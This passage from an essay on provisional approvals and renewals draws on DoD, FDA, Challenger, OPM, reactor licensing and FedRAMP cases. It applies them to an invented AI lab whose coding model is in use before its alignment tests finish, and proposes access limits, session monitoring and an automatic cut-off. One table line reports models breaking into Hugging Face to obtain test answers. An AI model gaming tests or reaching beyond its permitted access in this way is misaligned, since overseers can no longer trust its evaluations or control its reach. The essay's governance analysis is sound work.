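In 2014 the Department of Defense replaced these rules with *DoDI 8510.01*, which dropped the interim category. As amended in 2016, the instruction allowed a system with serious unfixed weaknesses to receive an authorisation with conditions instead.

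| | Interim authority, 2007 | Authorisation with conditions, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Serious but fixable weaknesses, or a shortened check | High risks that nobody can fix at once, in a system the mission needs |
| Who must agree at the start | The accrediting official, or the chief information officer for the worst weaknesses | The authorising official, with the chief information officer's permission |
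| First time limit | Permission ends within 180 days | The official should review it within six months |
| Next limit | 360 days in total, then normally denial | The chief information officer must give permission again after a year |

The new rules brought the military into line with the standards that civilian agencies used. InformationWeek's *Defense Department Adopts NIST Security Standards* describes a shift from a fixed set of checks, repeated every three years, to managing risk and monitoring systems continuously. This probably explains why the interim category disappeared. Officials who judge a system's overall risk can accept that risk and attach conditions, so they don't need a separate name for a system that fails some items on a fixed list but has to run anyway.

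The change brought in a senior decision-maker from the first day, when refusing was still fairly easy. But it also replaced an expiry date with a review date, so permission no longer ran out if nobody did anything. An official who misses the six-month review has broken a guideline, but the system presumably keeps running.

Authorisation with conditions is a sign-off in the sense used here, because an assessor must report on the system's overall risk before anyone decides. It suits a known weakness that somebody is willing to take responsibility for. It is a poor fit for a lab whose tests are still running, because nobody can responsibly accept a risk before knowing roughly how large it is. The older form, with a hard end date, is better there.

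### Whether deadlines make reviews worse

An expiry date puts pressure on reviewers, who may miss things when they hurry. Most of the evidence on this comes from the FDA. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the agency's reviews, and in return it aims to decide within a set time. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that by 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

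In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine comparing drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before its review deadlines with other new drugs. Safety problems later emerged more often in the near-deadline drugs. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, denied that the deadlines affected safety, and Carpenter later admitted to mistakes in the data. In his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, against 5% of 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*. Those percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few more mistakes could change the result considerably.

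*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with data from a longer period. It found that approvals piled up just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest this may be because officials close to a deadline give too little attention to a drug's label and to plans for managing its risks.

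Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, a group that included FDA staff, objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". One alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. A drug with a worrying trial result is more likely to reach the deadline, and would be more likely to cause problems whenever the FDA approved it.

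Later work has not settled the dispute. In a study that the BMJ summarised, 52 of about 220 new drugs won approval within 60 days of a deadline. After adjustment for other factors, their rate of later safety events was 1.9 times that of the rest. Drugs with short reviews had fewer such events, which suggests that speed alone isn't the problem, although easy cases probably get the shortest reviews. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) examined 219 drugs and found that few easily measured facts about a review predicted serious problems later.

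Approval dates provide a better test, because how hard a drug is to review should have little to do with the month in which the review ends. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, even without formal targets. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including deaths. Last-minute decisions are therefore probably somewhat worse, though researchers still disagree about how much of the harm formal deadlines cause. Abolishing formal deadlines might not help much, because regulators seem to set informal ones for themselves.

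Carpenter and colleagues studied deadlines for decisions, which they define as a target time plus a penalty for the decision-maker who misses it. At the FDA, a late decision was obvious at once, whereas the harm from a bad approval took years to appear. In a study that the BMJ summarised, the median time to the first safety event was 4.2 years. A reviewer who wanted to avoid blame therefore had a reason to decide on time, whether or not they were ready.

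When permission instead ends at the deadline, the users bear the penalty for a delay. If the invented lab's testers are late, the engineers lose the model, and the testers can truthfully report that they haven't finished. The engineers will press them to hurry, and managers may join in, as two OpenAI employees said their managers did before a launch. An expiry date is therefore safer than a forced decision only if the testers can let it pass without being punished. Leaving several days between the last test and the expiry date also helps, as does keeping that date away from holidays and product launches.

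Cohen and colleagues suggest another safeguard in the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. Regulators could put some of the drugs they approve in busy periods into a "holding tank" and review them again before the final go-ahead. A lab could do the same with any sign-off that arrives in the last two days of a provisional approval.

### Terms for the coding model

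The head of research in the invented case set a 14-day limit for tests that needed another 14 days. This left no time to repeat an unclear test, or even to read the results. If 30% of such reviews needed a repeat, the lab's chance of getting through ten models without a renewal would be 0.7^10, or about 3%, even if everyone worked on schedule. Renewals would be so common that engineers would soon learn to expect them.

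A 21-day limit leaves a week for one repeat and a decision. It doesn't prolong the trial when the tests finish on time, because the provisional approval ends as soon as the lab decides. But a flawed model may stay in use for up to a week longer when the tests run late, so the terms also need a way to stop the trial early.

| Question | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it, and for what? | 200 named engineers may use the model to write and check internal code. | The lab can tell when use has spread to other people or other work. |
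| What may it reach? | The model may read the code repository and propose changes, which a person must approve. It has no access to customer systems, model weights or the alignment tests. | A person sees each change before it enters shared code. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get test answers, so this one should have no route to its own. |
| How far may people depend on it? | Nobody may build the model into automated scripts, and each team keeps its old coding model working. | Work can continue if the lab withdraws the new model. |
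| What remains unfinished? | The tests for hiding errors, for working around restrictions and for behaviour in long sessions. The testers write down the pass marks before use begins. | People who have come to like a model may lower the standard for it. |
| Who must finish it? | The head of alignment testing answers for the results. The head of research supplies staff and computing power, and can't move testers to the next model until they finish. | Tests slip when testers run short of time, and the head of research controls their time. |
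| What stops it early? | A monitor covers every session. Any safety engineer on duty may halt all use if the model breaks a limit, and only the head of alignment testing may restart it. | The lab can act on bad news without waiting for the expiry date. |
| When does permission end? | At noon on day 21, or when the lab signs off or refuses, if that is sooner. | The tests need two weeks, and a repeat and a decision may need a third. |
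| What happens if nobody acts? | The access system removes the engineers' permissions automatically. An unfinished test never counts as a pass. | Nobody has to give an unpopular order, and the testers have no need to rush out a result. |
| Who may renew? | Only the chief executive, once, for up to seven days, after writing down which test is unfinished and why. The board receives a copy. | The head of research made the original decision and might not want to admit that it was a mistake. |

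The engineers would probably object most to the ban on scripts, and they would have a point. A new coding model could save the most time on automated, unattended work, which is also where the lab most needs to know how it behaves. The testers can get some of that evidence by running long sessions in a sandbox, but they will miss anything that happens only on the real network. This seems a reasonable sacrifice for three weeks. If the lab wanted to allow unattended work for longer, it should finish the test for long sessions first.

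Renewal by the chief executive is also a weak safeguard in a small company, where the chief executive may want the model more than anyone else. A board member could decide instead, though board members are often hard to reach at short notice. Seven days may be too short for a test that has gone badly wrong, but in that case the engineers should probably be using their old model anyway.

The automatic cut-off is worth testing early. On the third day, the lab could remove everyone's access for an hour and see what breaks. If an overnight job fails or a team can't release its code, somebody has already built the model into a script, and the lab has 18 days left to take it out.

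## Renewing an approval, and how renewal becomes routine

The first renewal is often reasonable. If the invented lab's testers get an unclear result on day 19, a few more days under the same restrictions may do little harm and keep a useful model in use. A second renewal is harder to defend, because the lab has learned that its estimate of the remaining work was wrong. By the fifth renewal, people may have stopped asking about the tests. Caps on extensions slow repeated renewals, but officials can usually grant exceptions, so it matters why they keep wanting to extend approvals.

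### More requests than reviews

Suppose people in an organisation ask to use 40 new systems a year, its reviewers can finish 30 reviews a year, and every system gets a provisional approval while it waits. The backlog grows by ten a year, so after three years 30 unreviewed systems are in use. If the reviewers always take the oldest request first, and each approval lasts six months, a new system faces the following wait:

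| Time since the start | Unreviewed systems in use | Wait for a new system | Renewals it will need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 4 months | None |
| 2 years | 20 | 8 months | 1 |
| 3 years | 30 | 12 months | 1 |
| 4 years | 40 | 16 months | 2 |
| 6 years | 60 | 24 months | 3 |

Every system that arrives after the first 18 months needs at least one renewal, even if the reviewers work without delay and no official is lenient.

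Renewals also take time. Once every system needs one, officials have about 40 a year to consider. If the reviewers also handle renewals, and each takes a tenth as long as a full review, they finish 26 reviews a year instead of 30, and the backlog grows by 14 a year instead of ten. They can get the time back by renewing approvals without looking at the systems, which makes renewal a formality.

If the organisation made everyone wait for the full review, the backlog would be the same, but 30 groups of users would be complaining, and management might hire more reviewers. Provisional approval removes the delay and therefore the complaints. The organisation needs to do a third more reviews a year to stop the backlog growing, and 50 a year to clear the 30 systems in three years. It could also waive the full review for the least risky systems, which is probably better than leaving them in a queue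 that never gets shorter.

AI labs may not notice such a backlog because they replace their models so quickly. If a review takes two weeks and engineers get a new version every ten days, testers who always switch to the latest version will never finish a review. The list of open reviews still stays short, because versions come off it when the lab retires them.

### Uneventful use as evidence

An official deciding on a renewal usually has one new fact: people have used the system for a while and nothing terrible has happened. This is weak evidence of safety, and a manager who treats it as proof is overconfident. If the invented lab starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its model has a fault that appears once in 10,000 sessions, 2,800 sessions without the fault should lower that chance only to about 8%.

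Experiments suggest that people make this mistake. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss (in which luck helped to avert a failure) or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, in effect giving credit for good luck. Ratings after a failure were significantly different.

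In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose between a safer and a riskier course in bad weather. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took the riskier option more often, apparently because the danger felt smaller. The researchers considered whether the group had reasonably learned something from the safe outcomes, but participants who already had the failure data should have learned little from a few lucky escapes.

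Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin tested how people respond to hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. People took fewer precautions the next time if they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more if they saw it as one that almost happened. Asking for the number of accidents on a renewal form therefore encourages complacency, and it might be better to ask what came closest to going wrong.

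These experiments are limited as evidence about renewals because the participants made hypothetical choices, mostly alone and in one sitting, with no customers to placate and no earlier approval of their own to defend. The results show that near misses can lower people's sense of danger, but not how often this leads an organisation to abandon a review.

### Precedent and the Challenger launches

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work.

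The Rogers Commission, which investigated the space shuttle Challenger accident, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

| Date | What engineers learned | How flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring. | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight. |
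| December 1982 | The backup ring might not work, so one failure could destroy the shuttle. | In March 1983 a headquarters official waived the rule requiring a backup. |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged main rings in two joints. | Analysts put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a ring had held in a test with 0.095 inches missing. |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot got past main rings and heat reached a backup ring. | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". |
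| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup eroded too. | Marshall blamed a weak leak test and raised the test pressure. |

After engineers discovered the April damage, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a *launch constraint* on the shuttle in July 1985. Under Marshall's rules, engineers then had to resolve the problem before flight unless they had good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. These waivers were closer to renewals in the sense used here, because NASA and Thiokol agreed that the joints needed fixing and were still working on them.

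Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint required him to present the latest damage at the review before each flight and check that it fell within earlier experience. This test gets easier to pass each time a flight survives worse damage than before, because that damage then counts as earlier experience. The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the practice to Russian roulette.

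Managers could also learn very little about a freezing launch from the earlier flights that had reassured them, because those launches had been warmer. Heat had damaged the rings on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. The night before the launch, managers compared temperatures only among the flights with damage, so they missed the pattern.

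The paperwork shrank as the problem became more familiar. By the time an 18-page analysis of the January 1985 damage reached the top-level review, it had become a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Senior officials who approved the last flight had never heard of the constraint or the six waivers. In December 1985, Marshall's engineering director wanted to close problems that had been open for more than about six months, although he had asked in September for the rings to get priority. Thiokol then proposed closing the ring problem. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, told the Commission that he had recommended this before anyone had a solution "because I was asked to do it."

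Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Challenger flew five days later without even a recorded waiver. If NASA had enforced its constraint, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground until engineers fixed the joints, and the accident would probably not have happened. The Commission thought that a detailed briefing in August 1985 had given headquarters enough information to require a fix.

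### Did the managers know?

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, the engineers and managers saw damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it under NASA's own procedures and judged it acceptable. Each judgement became the baseline for the next. They mostly followed the rules and did not think they were gambling. They saw the damage one flight at a time, whereas an outsider who saw it all at once might have been horrified.

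The rival view is that managers knew the danger and accepted it to keep flying on schedule. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work later in 1986, came closer to this view, blaming poor communication less than the failure of senior people at NASA and its contractors to act for years on a worsening problem. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a vice president in writing that a similar failure in one of the joints between segments could cause "loss of human life". In October a colleague opened a report on the effort to fix the rings with the word "HELP!" Two NASA officials told the Commission that the 1983 waiver was approved so that a flight could take off the following week, though the man who signed it denied this.

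Vaughan's explanation fits the earlier years, when many engineers thought the safety margin was adequate, better than late 1985, when Boisjoly and his colleague did not regard the damage as normal. But Mulloy imposed the constraint himself, and Thiokol and Marshall presented the whole history of damage to headquarters that August while still recommending flight. They would probably not have done this if they were hiding a gamble. The managers probably knew there was a risk but badly underestimated it because so many flights had come back.

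The disagreement affects how an organisation should handle renewals. The threat of punishment may deter a manager who knowingly risks other people's lives, but it does little to deter one who sincerely thinks the system is safe. In that case, the organisation needs someone who did not approve the earlier flights to decide on the renewal.

### Who pays for a refusal

An official who refuses a renewal stops people's work immediately and is easy to blame, while granting one usually has no visible consequence. If each renewal carries a 1% chance of a serious accident, an official who grants six has a 94% chance of never seeing one and may reasonably feel that their judgement is sound. But an organisation where ten officials each grant six has a 45% chance of at least one accident.

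Each renewal makes the next one harder to refuse. An official who has renewed an approval six times and refuses the seventh must explain what is different this time, or admit that the first six may have been mistakes. When an accident happens, astronauts or members of the public usually suffer most of the harm, rather than the official who renewed the approval.

The incentive to finish a review can be weak, as it was at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs human resources for the federal government and kept its background-check files. Federal computer systems need an *authorisation*, which is a full security assessment followed by formal approval to operate. OPM's systems normally needed a new one every three years. In the 2014 fiscal year, 21 systems were due for one and 11 didn't get it on time, according to *OPM*, an auditor's testimony to Congress (Esser, 2015). Those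 11 were nearly a quarter of OPM's 47 major systems. Two of them hosted more than 65% of the systems that OPM ran itself, and two others belonged to the office in charge of background investigations.

The auditors blamed the delays largely on the lack of consequences for owners of unauthorised systems. The owners also had to organise and pay for the authorisation, which gave them a reason to put it off. The auditors recommended that OPM's director consider shutting such systems down, but OPM shut down none of them. Offices that weren't careless also fell behind, including the auditors' own, which co-owned one of the 11 systems.

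### OPM's extension and the 2015 breach

In April 2015, OPM's chief information officer extended all authorisations that had expired or would expire by the end of September 2016. This could leave up to 23 systems without a thorough security assessment, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015). The officer reasoned that OPM was about to move its systems to a new infrastructure, where they would all need new authorisations anyway. But the move was at least five years from completion, long enough for nearly two full rounds of assessment.

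OPM called the extension a risk-based decision. The auditors replied that it could not have been one, because nobody had assessed the risks. Their objection applies to most renewals granted before a review is finished. OPM later scrapped its original plan for the move, and many of the systems kept running in the old environment without valid authorisation.

OPM then tried to catch up with a 30-day "sprint" in 2016, which took much longer and eventually covered 28 systems. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Security Assessment and Authorization* (2017) found that the assessors had lacked the information to judge the systems properly. They had also had too little time to assess the agency's main network, and their tests had probably missed weaknesses there that a thorough test would have found. OPM acknowledged the flaws and explained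 that it had wanted an initial level of compliance. It authorised the network for one year instead of the usual three, which was at least a candid way to handle a poor review. But the long backlog had led the agency to rush approvals, and the reviews were worse as a result.

Hackers stole sensitive personal information about millions of people from OPM in a breach that came to light in 2015. The April extension cannot have caused the breach, because OPM had detected one intruder in March 2014 and found another in April 2015, according to SecurityWeek. The 11 earlier lapses are more plausible contributors.

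Investigators disagreed about whether better management would have stopped the hackers. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the Republican majority's staff, concluded that the breach was preventable and counted the lapsed authorisations among the agency's failures. According to Nextgov's *Chaffetz details where OPM went wrong, warns about future* (2016), Democratic staff objected that the report said too little about contractors, whose stolen credentials had helped the attackers. Although the inspector general's office had warned OPM for years, it wrote that the attack might have been impossible to prevent even in the most advanced network.

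Finishing the 11 authorisations on time would probably not have prevented the breach. The auditors noted that an authorisation almost always uncovers significant problems, so the missing ones might well have found something useful, but they could have prevented the breach only if OPM had responded to a bad result by fixing a system or turning it off. OPM was already failing to fix one of its worst known weaknesses. None of its 47 major applications required staff to log in with an identity card as well as a password, although the government had told agencies to introduce this by the start of the 2012 fiscal year.

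### Reactors with provisional licences

Some American nuclear reactors ran without a final decision for far longer than OPM's systems did, apparently with much less harm. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission issued provisional operating licences that let new reactors sell electricity. The NRC lists eight reactors still licensed in 2017 that had received one: Dresden 2, Ginna, Monticello, Nine Mile Point 1, Oyster Creek, Palisades and both units at Point Beach. Dresden 2 in Illinois and Oyster Creek in New Jersey began on provisional licences in 1969 and did not get full-term licences until 1991.

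These licences posed a more direct risk to the public than the 1956 permit in the Detroit case, which allowed only construction. They also became an ordinary part of the system. An older NRC table, *U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*, has an abbreviation for the provisional licence alongside those for loading fuel, running at low power and running at full power.

American administrative law made it easy to leave the final decision open. If a licence holder applies for a new licence on time, the old one generally stays in force until the agency decides. The reactor therefore kept running while the review was unfinished, and its owner lost nothing by waiting. Under the invented lab's terms, by contrast, the engineers lose the model if nobody acts.

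None of the eight reactors melted down. In 1982 a steam generator tube burst at Ginna, in New York State, while the plant's licence was still provisional, and a small amount of radioactivity escaped. Investigators traced the rupture to a piece of metal left inside the generator during earlier work, which a licensing review is unlikely to have found. It is therefore hard to identify any harm that a prompt final licence would have prevented.

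The delay was relatively safe because the regulator had reviewed each plant before letting it operate, kept inspecting the plants, and could order changes at any time. It had not made a final decision, but most of the supervision went on without one. An AI lab that renews an approval before finishing its alignment tests has no such protection unless it monitors the model closely and acts on what it finds.

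The list is also biased because it covers only plants that still had operating licences in 2017. It leaves out reactors that had closed by then, including any that closed because of safety problems. The regulator may have been right to grant the full licences, but by 1991 a refusal would have shut down a plant that had supplied electricity for more than 20 years, and the regulator would have needed a very strong reason to do that.

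### High-risk AI in American agencies

In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget set the first deadline for reviewing the government's riskier uses of AI. Its *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* required safeguards for uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to halt any use that did not meet the requirements by 1 December, according to FedScoop.

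Very few uses had to stop. Agencies initially reported 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and 206 of them (91%) received extensions of up to a year, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. The government's own account, *AI in Action*, describes the extensions as granted "in select cases". A later version of the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* raised the total to 351 uses, so the share may have been nearer 59% if OMB gave no further extensions.

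A use needed an extension even if it lacked only a single safeguard, so the extensions were less serious than they sound. By mid-December, agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Still, assessments and evaluations were among the requirements agencies most often asked to postpone, and they are the parts of a review most likely to turn up a reason to stop.

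OMB looked at why each agency had missed the deadline, what the agency was doing to catch up and how it would limit the risks in the meantime. It also considered whether switching off the AI would interrupt important government services, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. This is sensible, since people may depend on those services, but it gives an agency a stronger claim to an extension the more it relies on an unreviewed system. In the Detroit case, the government conceded that the regulator could not consider the company's investment, whereas OMB openly gave weight to a similar kind of dependence.

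A new administration replaced the rules before the extensions ran out. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put similar safeguards in place for "high-impact" uses or safely discontinue them. Some uses that had missed the December 2024 deadline could therefore have run for another 16 months without breaking any rule. The new definition did not match the old one exactly, so it isn't clear how many did.

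Agencies had other ways to keep a system running under the 2025 memo. They could exempt a pilot from the safeguards if it was limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certified it, but the memo set no maximum length for pilots. The officer could also waive a requirement for a particular use if meeting it would increase the overall risk or get in the way of critical operations. Waivers had fairly strict conditions. The officer had to put the reasons in writing, report them to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that the waiver was still valid, and the agency had to publish a summary.

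FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which reports that agencies had rarely used waivers when the deadline passed. The Energy Department had waived an independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, though it did not classify the tool as high-impact. It had also moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the high-impact category, so the safeguards no longer applied to them. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The reclassifications may have been correct, since a tool that helps staff write emails probably doesn't decide anybody's rights. But an agency that reclassifies a system just before a deadline avoids both the review and the yearly work of justifying a waiver.

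Other agencies were simply late. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no updates. Homeland Security had been working through a long partial government shutdown. It was also using Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database.

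The deadline had some effect. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard entries for 90 high-impact uses in operation and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. That record is better than OPM's. The auditors advised OPM to consider shutdowns, but it shut nothing down as a result.

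These inventories do not link any particular injury to a missing safeguard, so there is no known harm that a finished review would clearly have prevented. But some of the safeguards are also how harm is discovered by agencies, which must monitor high-impact systems for bad effects and give people a way to appeal. If an agency has not set up an appeal process for a facial recognition tool, a person the tool wrongly identifies may have no way to get the mistake recorded, and the official considering the next extension will see another year without a reported problem.

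## Refusing or withdrawing approval from a system already in use

An official who stops renewing a provisional approval has to decide what happens to the people already using the system. The official can grant full approval after a successful review without disrupting them, but refusing approval because the review went badly or nobody could finish it takes away a system they rely on. American officials faced this decision in 2024 over a Microsoft product that holds some of the government's most sensitive information.

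### A cloud service that spread during its review

The US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to review the security of cloud services centrally, so that each agency wouldn't have to do its own review. But FedRAMP's small staff couldn't keep up with the applications, so many agencies reviewed products themselves against FedRAMP's standards. They could then use a product while FedRAMP's review was still open.

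The Justice Department took this route with Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Microsoft services that includes email, according to a March 2026 investigation by ProPublica. After an outside firm and the department each evaluated the product, the department's deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, approved it in early 2020. FedRAMP began its review that April and publicly listed GCC High as "in process", which gave Microsoft free publicity. Under the definitions used here, the Justice Department had approved its own use of the product. Other agencies that adopted it before FedRAMP finished had something much closer to a provisional approval, because they took the department's decision as a sign that GCC High met federal standards.

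FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moves between servers and how Microsoft encrypts it on the way. Microsoft said that drawing these for every service was too challenging, so the reviewers asked it to start with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where along the way it encrypts and decrypts the data. This continued for the next three years. The two sides would meet, months would pass, and Microsoft would send something the reviewers considered incomplete or irrelevant.

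Microsoft blames the delay on FedRAMP. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the program, said there was no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing from them. The company says it provided comprehensive documentation and found other ways to share what the diagrams would have shown. Its complaint is fair for the early exchanges, but FedRAMP later gave Microsoft a template describing the detail it expected, and members of the review team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such information.

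The outside assessors' views are also in dispute. A former FedRAMP reviewer said both firms Microsoft hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted in 2020 that they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to comment. Microsoft was paying both firms, so they had a reason to keep any doubts out of an official report, but the claim that they had doubts comes from one unnamed person.

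In 2023 Chinese hackers stole emails from senior officials who used GCC, a cheaper version of the product, which had already received FedRAMP authorisation. The White House asked for a briefing, and FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, left believing it would support him if he stood firm. That October he told Microsoft that the review was over and that the company would have to start again if it still wanted authorisation. His staff had held 18 technical sessions and still did not have the diagrams. They had spent 480 hours on the review over three and a half years, which is about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, so most of the delay was waiting.

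Agencies kept using GCC High after Conrad's decision. Microsoft mainly faced embarrassment, since having to apply again would show customers that something was wrong. At a meeting in December 2023, Rogers sat on Microsoft's side of the table and criticised FedRAMP's work. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept what the Justice Department and the assessor had already found.

Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The reviewers set aside the argument about diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. They got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft looked for security weaknesses and how quickly it fixed them. They reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says FedRAMP never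 sent it this feedback.

FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. According to an internal summary, a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product, and it was "better value" to authorise it with conditions for continued oversight. FedRAMP attached a report to warn other agencies about the deficiencies and unknown risks.

### How users become advocates

Rogers had won praise for modernising the Justice Department's computing. If hackers broke into GCC High while it lacked FedRAMP's approval, people would blame her, and she could not easily move the department to another product. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hire and her earlier decisions. The risk of blame and the difficulty of switching are enough to explain why she defended the product, and any official who had moved a large department onto it would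 have had the same reasons.

A Pentagon requirement meant to protect military information gave defence companies a different reason to want approval. Contractors had to use cloud products that met FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft sold GCC High to firms such as Boeing as meeting those standards. When the review stalled, some contractors worried that they were breaking the rules and might lose their contracts. Pentagon officials then called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

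Refusal can also become the wrong decision even if the reviewers learn nothing new. Suppose a new system is worth 10 units more to an agency than its old one, and a serious security flaw would cost the agency 200. Before the agency adopts the system, a reviewer should refuse it if the chance of such a flaw is above 5%. Once the agency is using the system and switching back would cost 30, the reviewer should withdraw approval only if the chance is above 20%. A reviewer whose estimate stays at 10% should therefore refuse the system before adoption but let the agency keep it afterward.

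FedRAMP's reasoning in December 2024 may therefore have been correct, and the mistake may have been letting GCC High spread for almost five years while the basic questions went unanswered. The number of agencies using it is, by itself, only a weak argument for approval, because wider use increases both the disruption from a refusal and the number of agencies a breach would expose.

The best defence of the episode is that GCC High improved on what it replaced. Justice Department officials thought the cloud was better than the old government-run data centres, and reviewers who demand perfection can leave people with something worse. ProPublica does not report that anyone has hacked GCC High itself. Still, nobody knows how large the improvement was, because the reviewers never saw enough of the system to judge. The argument also supports moving to some cloud service, but not GCC High in particular.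 Agencies could have put more pressure on Microsoft or looked harder at its competitors while they were still choosing.

Conditions appeal to a reviewer in this position because users keep the system and the reviewer keeps some influence. But they work only if somebody checks that they are met. After budget cuts under the Trump administration, FedRAMP had about two dozen employees, and its director said they were entirely focused on issuing new authorisations. Microsoft says it has met the conditions. In its account of the authorisation, it stresses that a provider must keep reporting on its security and that agencies make the final decision to accept the risk. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, also says it isn't the program's job to decide whether a service is secure enough. But many agencies rely on FedRAMP because they lack the staff to do a thorough review.

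In 2025, Justice Department officials learned from a ProPublica article, rather than through FedRAMP's oversight, that engineers in China were helping to maintain the department's Microsoft cloud systems. The department generally allowed only US citizens to do such work. Microsoft had used the same arrangement in GCC High. The company says it told officials about the engineers before 2020, but the written security plan did not mention them. Microsoft has since ended the practice.

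FedRAMP's conditions were also harder to enforce than those of Britain's nuclear regulator, which gave Westinghouse a numbered list of 51 issues to resolve. FedRAMP could not write such a list for the parts of GCC High it had never managed to examine. One reviewer told the Justice Department that the team couldn't "even quantify the unknowns".

### Selling a drug before proving that it helps

GCC High is a single case, and much of the evidence about it comes from internal documents and unnamed officials. Drug regulators have kept public records of a similar practice for more than 30 years. In 1992 the FDA introduced *accelerated approval* for drugs that treat serious diseases and offer an advantage over existing treatments. A company normally has to show that its drug gives patients a clinical benefit, such as a longer life. Under accelerated approval, it can instead show an effect on a *surrogate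 measure*, such as tumour shrinkage, that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit.

The company can then start selling the drug, but must complete a *confirmatory trial* to find out whether patients benefit. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw it if the trial fails. Provisional approval has a clear purpose here, because some patients would die waiting for the trial.

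The broadest count of unfinished confirmatory trials is in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general. The FDA's drug centre had granted accelerated approval to 278 drug applications by the end of 2021, and 104 of them still had incomplete trials. In 35 cases at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and four of these were between five and nearly 12 years late. The government's Medicare and Medicaid health programmes spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021.

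The 35 late applications are a third of the unfinished ones but only about an eighth of the total, so lateness was not the norm. The count probably understates lateness a little, because it leaves out applications whose trials finished late.

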